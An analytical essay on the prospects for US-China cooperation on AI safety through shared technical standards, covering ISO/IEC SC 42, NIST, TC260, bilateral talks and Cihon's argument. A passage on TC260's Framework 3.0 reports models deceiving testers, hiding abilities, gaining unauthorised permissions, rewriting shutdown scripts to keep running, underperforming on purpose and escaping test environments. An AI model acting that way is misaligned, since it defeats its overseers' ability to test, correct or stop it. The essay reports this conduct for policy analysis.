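# The case for US-China cooperation on AI safety through shared standards

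## AI standards, the bodies that write them, and the state of US-China talks

The United States has roughly 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The two governments treat AI as a contest, and no treaty between them limits what their companies may build or release. Some researchers who worry about severe harm from AI, such as its use in making weapons or a system that its operators can no longer control, think technical standards could still spread safety practices between the two countries. Companies in rival countries already build shipping containers to the same dimensions, which did not require their governments to trust each other first. These researchers hope something similar could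 work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Standards, laws, treaties and tests

A standard is a written, agreed specification for a product, a test or a way of working. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. The shipping container standard, for example, sets the size of the container and the shape of its corner fittings, so that a crane in Rotterdam can lift a container packed in Shenzhen. Companies are not fined for building containers of other sizes, but few ports want to handle them.

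A state can punish people who break its laws. A treaty binds states, which must then make their own companies comply. In practice, voluntary standards can also carry legal weight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an officially adopted standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act, so following the standard is the easiest way to comply. Chinese law divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones, but a regulator can give a recommended standard force by checking companies against it.

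An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons. To test whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen, an evaluator has to decide which questions to ask, whether the model may search the web or run software, how hard to push when it refuses, and what score counts as alarming. Two honest teams that make these choices differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A standard for evaluations would settle some of these choices in advance. With a standard in place, two countries could also accept each other's test results, which trade officials call mutual recognition.

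Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares testing AI models with crash-testing cars but explains where the comparison fails. AI tests in both countries are young, technically difficult and "largely nonstandardized". AI products also change after release, as developers update the models and users discover abilities that nobody had noticed before.

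### The bodies that write them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which both have offices in Geneva, write many of the world's industrial standards. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country, not governments. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, holds the American seat at ISO, while the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, holds the Chinese one. In 2017, ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology set up a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42 for short). The American institute provides the secretariat for SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018.

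A new standard begins with a proposal, usually from a national body. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of them must also promise to supply experts. Those experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the result, draft the text in a working group. The committee then circulates the draft to national bodies for comment, and the working group revises it, often more than once. A wider group of national bodies then votes on the text. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating countries favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. The process commonly takes about three years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

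Each country has one vote in ISO, which considers consensus reached when no important interest has a sustained objection on a point of substance. This does not require unanimity, so neither the United States nor China can block a text with its vote alone, though either can slow one down by objecting while the experts are still drafting.

SC 42's best-known standard is probably ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. An outside auditor can certify that a company does these things. The standard does not set a level of dangerous capability above which a company must withhold a model.

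The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the American agency with the most to offer here. It does research on measurement and publishes voluntary guidance. It does not regulate or cast the American vote at ISO, although its staff join the American teams of experts. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes CAISI as having more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. Its agreements with AI companies are voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it evaluate models before release, Tanner and colleagues note, and Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024.

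The center's position within the government is shaky. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a separate process, also voluntary, through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead that process, and NIST is only consulted. That same month, according to press reports that Asia Society cites, administration officials told the center to pause publishing its evaluation reports.

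Many of China's AI safety standards are written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 also issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader guidance document first published in September 2024. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and, as Asia Society notes, covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. There was a version 3.0 by September 2026. A different domestic committee prepares China's positions at SC 42, so a practice that TC260 adopts does not automatically become a Chinese proposal at ISO and IEC.

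China also has no close match for the American testing center. The nearest equivalent is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks called the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders unveiled in February 2025. Several members test models, but the network itself does not.

There are possible venues besides ISO and IEC. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments, also writes technical standards. At the ITU's AI summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating models. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with a planned headquarters in Shanghai.

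### Who makes the case

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon argues that international standards bodies such as ISO and IEC can spread safety practices among developers and across borders, and urges AI researchers to take part in their work. Cihon wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks that closed in 2024.

Much of the evidence on China comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. It publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China and a yearly report on the state of AI safety there, most recently in July 2026. It also organises Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries talk without representing their governments.

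The narrower proposals come from the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Scott Singer, the initiative's co-director, wants the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, with firm limits on what each side reveals. His colleague Matt Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own AI safety and exchanges some knowledge with the other, without needing binding agreements.

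The opposing view is that standards are themselves a field of competition, and that the United States should contest China's influence over them.

### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, the Chinese brought foreign policy experts to get US export controls lifted, and the meeting achieved little. Asia Society's briefing agrees about the outcome but describes a US team led by officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, with technical expertise "sorely lacking". The accounts may differ partly because they compare the Americans with different people. Officials with technology portfolios look technical next to the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which led the Chinese team,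 but much less so next to people whose job is testing models.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a result Concordia's newsletter credits to the Geneva dialogue. In Asia Society's judgement, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries by mid-2026. It is a statement of principle about one military decision and includes no specification or test.

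Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years. They returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. But the Chinese announcement did not specify the dialogue's scope, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Officials also gave somewhat different signals. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more.

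Part of the impetus came from Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities that the US company Anthropic had given a limited release. Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that they then grew concerned that Chinese networks would be exposed to tools China could not obtain. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol of best practices on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication.

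Some Chinese scholars were already asking for technical work. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured exchanging evaluation methods, provided that China was not "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Neither scholar speaks for the government, but Cai's condition matters for any plan to use American tests as the common starting point.

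Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first text from both sides. Each side announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both wordings, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and claimed that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither passage mentions a standard or an evaluation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but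 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel.

Testing entered the official agenda on November 10, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that the Americans expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come in public to discussing shared evaluations. But Bessent was forecasting an exchange of practices, which would fall well short of agreement on a common one.

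Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one safeguard Bessent described the next day, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. To turn it into anything like a standard, the two militaries would have to define a "major" operation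 and decide what counts as human involvement.

None of these meetings has publicly produced a shared standard or test. The official results are a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, an incident channel without published rules, a promise of minimum guardrails, and an understanding about military AI that neither side has explained. Finance officials, diplomats and trade negotiators have conducted the talks, outside ISO and SC 42.

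Asia Society's explanation, which does not depend on bad faith, is that in both countries the people who know how to test models mostly lack authority, while the agencies with authority mostly cannot test models. A president can agree to a dialogue quickly, but agreeing on a test procedure requires someone with both the knowledge to write it and the power to commit a government to it. This explanation seems right but incomplete. As the briefing accepts, mistrust and rivalry would remain even if both governments brought expertise and authority together. The two presidents are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

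## Peter Cihon's argument that international standards can spread safety practices

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, begins with the worry that competition between countries will weaken regulation. Governments want AI companies to grow within their borders, so they may speed up development without adding oversight to match. A company can put pressure on a strict government without moving abroad or threatening to, because officials know that it could move. Cihon admits in a footnote that researchers do not often find such races to the bottom, since policies and corporate investments change slowly. He expects the stakes in AI to overcome this inertia, but he does not show that they will, and the need for international rules depends on this assumption to a fair degree.

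Cihon proposes using ISO, IEC and other existing standards bodies. A new AI agency might suit the job well, but someone would have to design it first, and it could take over existing standards once it opened.

Cihon suggests that a simple safety standard could have researchers fill in a checklist before they start a project, recording what the system is meant to do, how they have made it robust and how they will check its behaviour. A later version could define high-risk projects, set out precautions for each level of risk and have outside certifiers monitor a lab's use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. He also wants a common way to measure what AI systems can do, which a future international agreement could refer to.

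Such standards could build trust between rivals. A lab that publicly commits to a specific standard reveals something about how it works without publishing its models or methods, and governments can add firmer agreements later. Cihon cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a precedent. It was a framework agreement that prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol and its binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. This supports starting small, but both agreements were treaties between governments, so they do not show that a voluntary technical standard can serve as the starting point.

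Standards also make an industry more efficient, which could speed up AI development and intensify the race that worries Cihon. He replies that standards bodies will do this efficiency work anyway, so people who care about safety should take part. He wants them to join early, because standards work grows more political as more money depends on it, as it had in mobile telephony. AI standards work was already somewhat political. In United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*, a blog post from July 2019, Cihon describes how the United States and China both sought to lead SC 42. Under a compromise, the United States got the secretariat, Beijing hosted the first meeting, and an American employee of the Chinese company Huawei became chair.

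### Network and enforced standards

Cihon sorts standards by why companies follow them. Companies follow a network standard because each gains when others follow it too. A laptop maker that ignored Wi-Fi would struggle to sell laptops, so nobody has to enforce the standard. An enforced standard limits harm to others, such as pollution. Each company would rather let its competitors bear the cost, so it takes outside pressure, such as audits or regulation, to make companies comply. Either kind of standard can cover a product or a process (a way of working).

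| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001), which helps buyers get consistent work from suppliers in different countries |
| **Enforced** | Paper from sustainably managed forests, which outside certifiers trace through the supply chain (Forest Stewardship Council) | Environmental management (ISO 14001), which outside auditors certify |

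A safety standard for AI research would be an enforced process standard. Cihon thinks such a standard is unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers, and he knows of no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research.

### An illustrative example with two labs

Cihon compares the problem of enforced standards to the prisoner's dilemma, where two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

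Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to adopt a burdensome safety practice, such as delaying every new model for extra testing. The table shows the score of the lab making the choice.

| | The other lab adopts | The other lab does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | 3 | 0 |
| **Do not adopt** | 4 | 1 |

A lab gains one point by skipping the practice, whatever the other lab does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both labs therefore skip it and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had followed it.

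The scores change if only adopters can get a certificate worth *b* points, perhaps because large customers insist on it. If the other lab adopts, adopting scores 3 + *b* and not adopting scores 4. If the other lab doesn't adopt, the scores are *b* and 1. Adopting is therefore the better choice in both cases if *b* is greater than 1. This illustrates Cihon's point that an institution can favour cooperation by creating benefits that it can withhold.

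The US government can refuse to buy from an uncertified American lab, but it has much less to withhold from a Chinese lab that sells mainly to Chinese customers. Say the certificate is worth 1.5 to the American lab and 0.5 to the Chinese one. The American lab adopts the practice and the Chinese lab does not, which leaves them with payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The American lab is still slightly better off than if neither had adopted, but officials in Washington who care about the gap between the two countries would probably not accept this result. Avoiding it would require Beijing to put pressure on its own labs, or buyers in other countries where both labs compete to demand the certificate from both.

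Buyers also cannot see much of what a research standard would govern. A hospital can test the chatbot it is buying, but it cannot tell whether the developer took precautions during an internal experiment a year earlier. If a lab can get the certificate without following the practice, honest and dishonest labs both receive *b*, and the incentive to follow the practice disappears. Suppose audits catch a cheating lab with probability *p*, and the only penalty is losing the certificate. A lab then does better by following the practice than by cheating only if *p* × *b* is greater than 1. With *b* at 1.5, auditors would have to catch more than two-thirds of cheating labs. To do that, they would need to look closely at how a lab works, which is the access a lab would least want to give inspectors from a rival country.

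The example leaves out any benefit of the practice to the lab itself. If extra testing prevents an expensive accident, the avoided loss counts in the same way as *b*, without any need for enforcement. The case for shared standards is therefore easier to make for practices that protect the developer than for those that mainly protect everyone else.

### Trade rules, purchasing, regulation and multinational firms

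The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member countries to use international standards in their technical regulations where effective and appropriate ones exist. The agreement applies to old laws as well as new ones, so a new ISO standard can expose an existing national rule to challenge. Suppose SC 42 published a product standard on how an AI system should fail safely. If China or the United States regulated the same subject, it would have to use the ISO text or justify departing from it, but neither country would have to regulate the subject.

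Cihon concedes that the agreement has other limits. It covers products and related processes, so it excludes basic research, and scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital goods. Countries may also depart from a standard over urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security if they notify the WTO and explain why. Few disputes under the agreement have ended successfully. For 2015, Cihon counts about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns raised and six disputes. Between the United States and China, the security exception is probably the most damaging limit, since either government could plausibly invoke it for almost any frontier model.

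Governments can also impose standards as customers. At the US Department of Defense, a manager who wants a supplier to follow a standard cites it in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and later checks the work against it. The standard can govern how a supplier works as well as what it delivers, so it covers more of a company's work than the trade rules do. But managers can choose not to use a standard, and a company that does not want the contract can ignore it.

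Regulation is the strongest of these levers within a single country. According to Cihon, China is among the countries that refer to international standards in national rules. But a regulator has to choose the standard, and the European Union has so far not chosen ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry the AI Act's presumption of compliance because it has not been cited in the EU's Official Journal.

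Multinational firms can spread standards across borders. If one large market requires a standard, a firm may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, and may then lobby other governments to impose it on competitors. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which faced American restrictions on ozone-depleting chemicals and then pressed for a global ban. Firms can also require their suppliers to follow standards. This pressure may be weaker in AI. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that companies in many different industries buy the same general-purpose models, so no single buyer has the power over AI developers that a dominant retailer has over its suppliers. The process in the DuPont example also works best when competitors share a market, so an American lab with few customers in China has little reason to follow Chinese rules at home or to lobby Beijing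 for stricter ones.

### The record of ISO 14001

Cihon's best evidence that companies will pay to follow an enforced standard is ISO 14001, which covers how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. By 2017 it had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. Companies sought certification largely for their reputation with environmental regulators. The standard also spread to middling companies that did not market themselves as green, which gives some reason to hope that safety practices could spread beyond the most careful AI labs.

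Cihon acknowledges that ISO 14001 "has not solved larger environmental challenges" and says that this should temper expectations for AI. The number of certificates measures how widely a management practice spread, not how much pollution it prevented. This matters more for AI than for most kinds of pollution. The air improves if half the world's factories become a little cleaner, but a single careless AI lab could cause a catastrophe no matter how many others hold certificates. ISO 14001 also relied on regulators whose good opinion mattered enough for companies to pay for certification, and frontier AI has few such regulators so far.

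### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a stronger source of pressure. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify whole countries, not individual companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the country would have to license firms that train large models, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips.

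A country might even have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. International rules often go unenforced because each government hopes another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Here, punishment would be the default, and a government that wanted to be lenient would have to make the political effort to change the rules.

Civil aviation already has a safety regime somewhat like this, and both the US and China take part in it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee air safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short, and China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the UN agency's minimum standards.

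In the two-lab example, the scheme would raise *b* for a Chinese lab by making its access to foreign markets depend on China's certification. Chinese and American regulators would each inspect only their own country's labs, which reduces the risk of spying. Trager and colleagues accept that some risk would remain, because the people who write the standards may need to know how the newest models work. They also observe that the great powers shared an interest in safe flights and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while their interests in AI diverge. If a key market left the strict version of the scheme, others might follow.

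The threat of trade restrictions is also weaker between the United States and China than it would be elsewhere. The United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China, and Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, so China could meet all of the organisation's requirements and still not get the chips. Trager and colleagues argue that import bans would be legal under the security exceptions in trade law, which also weaken the trade enforcement Cihon relies on. But a government could cite the same exceptions to shut out a rival that had been certified. Their proposal addresses weak enforcement better than Cihon's does, but it requires far more political agreement, and standards were appealing because they might work without that agreement.

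### What SC 42 has published since 2019

SC 42 has grown since Cihon wrote. In December 2020 it had six published standards and 31 participating countries, according to ISO. By June 2026 ISO's catalogue listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. Forty-five countries were participating by the time of Roberts and Ziosi's study. The published documents cover subjects such as terminology, data quality, bias, risk management and the robustness of neural networks.

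None of those 92 titles mentions frontier models or catastrophic risks. The closest are three drafts: guidance on risks in generative AI, a document on red teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), and a list of the data an AI incident report should contain. Work on the red teaming and incident drafts had barely started. A developer could apply SC 42's general guidance on risk management to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but would have to look elsewhere for which tests to run and which results should stop a release.

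ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, is the closest SC 42 has come to the certifiable process standard that Cihon wanted. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that companies such as Anthropic were beginning to use it. But they describe ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception to the generally low adoption of international AI standards. Adoption was low partly because industry groups and government institutes were producing similar documents faster and in closer contact with the labs.

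Most work on severe risks has happened in those other places. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and Google, reports in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that more than a dozen frontier developers have published their own safety frameworks. The group told NIST that testing under these frameworks differs significantly from testing for other AI, for instance because it often involves much more detailed analysis of possible threats. This suggests that a general AI standard would need changes to cover frontier models.

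Formal standards work on these risks began in the United States in 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts to help write a framework for risks unique to frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The American committee responsible for the project also prepares US positions for SC 42, so the text could later become an international proposal. Cihon recommended this kind of route in 2019, citing Adobe's transfer of the PDF format to ISO. But the project is American for now, and if the text is nearly finished when it reaches SC 42, Chinese experts may see it as a framework the United States has defined alone, which Cai Cuihong warned against.

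Roberts and Ziosi doubt that ISO should write detailed standards for frontier AI, because its process is so slow that a test method could be out of date before the vote. They would have ISO standardise well-established management practices and leave detailed tests to faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes. Their case study was fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as methods, so it may overstate how hard it would be to agree on a test for help with making pathogens. ISO's slowness would still be a problem for such a test. This division of labour seems to have begun, since two SC 42 documents on testing now refer to benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) also divides the work by country. It suggests that the United States and China cooperate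 on process standards, such as plans for responding to incidents, while the United States and its partners set safety thresholds among themselves. That would exclude China from the standards that would do most to restrain a dangerous model.

The leading labs' involvement has changed less than SC 42's output. In 2019 Cihon found that, of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft took part in the American committee that feeds into SC 42. INCITS's *AI* page shows that employees of both held offices on it in 2024. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. They suggested that newer labs have little incentive to learn the process because AI models, unlike the internet, can work without common standards. The Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI firms founded, is now a formal liaison to SC 42, as Cihon recommended. According to ISO, this status lets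 it comment on drafts but not vote.

China takes part in SC 42 through its national body, which supplied the head of one of the working groups as of November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has dramatically increased its participation and leadership across ISO and IEC. It is much harder to establish whether engineers from the leading Chinese labs help to draft AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi note that there is very little public data on who drafts standards and no public dataset of which companies follow them. This is a practical obstacle to the trust that Cihon hoped for, because American and Chinese labs have no register in which to check whether their competitors in the other country have adopted a standard.

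## Whether China and the United States mean the same thing by AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who uses it about AI may be thinking of a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent, a thief who copies a model, or an answer that criticises the Communist Party. Translators sometimes write "safety/security", as Ding does in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that also tests models. Two presidents can endorse "AI safety" without settling which of these they mean, but people who write a test have to decide what it covers.

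### Concordia AI's evidence

Concordia AI published its first report on the state of AI safety in China in October 2023. It argues that China takes severe risks seriously, citing official documents, expert statements and research. In the spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months and identified 11 groups behind many of them. Some of these researchers worked on making models forget dangerous knowledge, while others tested models for signs of power-seeking.

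For the July 2026 edition, Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up about 58% from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A conference deadline could explain some of the difference between two single months, but output has almost quadrupled since early 2024. Concordia now identifies 28 key groups. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

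Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, so the count is weak evidence of what companies do before releasing a model. Nick Corvino, an essayist quoted in EconoTimes, says researchers outside established institutions have "basically no money".

Concordia has a stake in the subject because it advises companies on safety, tests models for pay and helped write one of the main Chinese risk frameworks. But it also publishes unwelcome results. In May 2026 its *AI Safety in China* reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated.

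### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared the two countries more systematically. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, corporate white papers and technical reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or governance approach it discussed, which produced 430 quotations.

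They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries, moderate if there was some agreement but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
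| **Moderate** | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The strong agreement is mostly on subjects that matter for any software product. The topics closest to catastrophic harm are in the middle row, and the details there are less encouraging than "moderate" suggests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon compared with what they could already find on the internet. CAICT's 2024 safety benchmark included hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography.

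These approaches can produce opposite results for the same model. For example, a model that refuses to write out a recipe for a nerve agent but helps a user fix each failed step in the laboratory could pass a test for forbidden content and fail a test of how much it helps someone make the agent.

Both governments at least wanted standards for evaluations. Biden's order called for standardised evaluations, and the Standardization Administration of China called for standards on evaluation methods.

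The study is a better guide to early 2024 than to the present, because the American meaning of "safety" has since changed. Siddiqui and colleagues gathered the texts in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance said soon afterwards that the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

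The grades also depend heavily on judgement. Two authors graded each overlap independently and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not formally measure how often its coders agreed. Another team might well have put dangerous capabilities in the bottom row. Some of the Chinese government documents also came from Concordia's 2023 report, so the study is only partly an independent check on Concordia.

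### What TC260 has written

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has not moved steadily towards American concerns. An early 2024 version of its safety requirements for generative AI services mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a later draft dropped the reference. The committee may have thought the subject belonged in a different document, or may not have thought it urgent.

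Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons again and introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

The Framework is influential even though it is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the internet regulator has held back from new binding laws and instead exerts its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks version 2.0 could preview future technical standards and possibly regulations.

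TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Much of it would be familiar to an American safety researcher. The framework warns that models may deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities, and acquire computer permissions and outside resources without authorisation. It describes reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep running, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. The preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework's principles include studying shared norms for catastrophic risks and coordinating technical standards between countries.

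Other parts would be much harder to share. Innovation is the Framework's first priority. Its list of supply chain risks includes certain countries' use of export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. TC260 therefore counts American chip controls as an AI safety problem. No American negotiator would accept that entry in a joint list of risks, although a standard for testing models could easily leave it out.

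Also on September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The ministry dismissed Amodei's idea of a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", according to Channing Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. The rebuke is consistent with the Framework, because Beijing can worry about losing control of AI and still distrust an American company's plan for preventing it, especially one that would keep China in second place. In Lim's reading, Beijing wants an equal seat where AI standards are set. Trump also attacked efforts to constrain AI, calling them a "sick conspiracy".

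The gap between the Framework and TC260's more practical documents is better evidence against the optimists. In September 2025, the same month as version 2.0 of the Framework, the committee issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. They would give little help to an engineer whose model tried to copy itself to another server.

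TC260 has since given the subject more staff and status. In March 2026 it set up a working group devoted to AI safety, whose vice-chairs include officials from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the committee's priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
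- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate people, such as AI companions
- the safety of AI agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Work on agents and guardrails could address loss of control and misuse. But a test for dangerous capabilities is not on the list.

### Chinese tests and mutual recognition

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the working group. At its first meeting, on March 31, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. This is a significant request from someone who oversees Chinese safety standards, though it is not binding.

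Zhou's lab, Shanghai AI Lab, offers the best Chinese example of work that American testers could use. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which has "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The lab also tested models for several of these risks, using Inspect, software from the British government's AI institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the lab's work had moved closer to American and British evaluations in both its methods and the risks it studied, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by Scott Singer.

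Clark's remark is encouraging for shared methods, but mutual recognition also requires two teams to get similar results on the same model, and similar methods do not guarantee that.

CAICT's benchmark has moved in the same direction, at least on paper. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In 2025, however, CAICT published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year left out many of the new categories. The industry ministry's work on a safety benchmark that July also targeted concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

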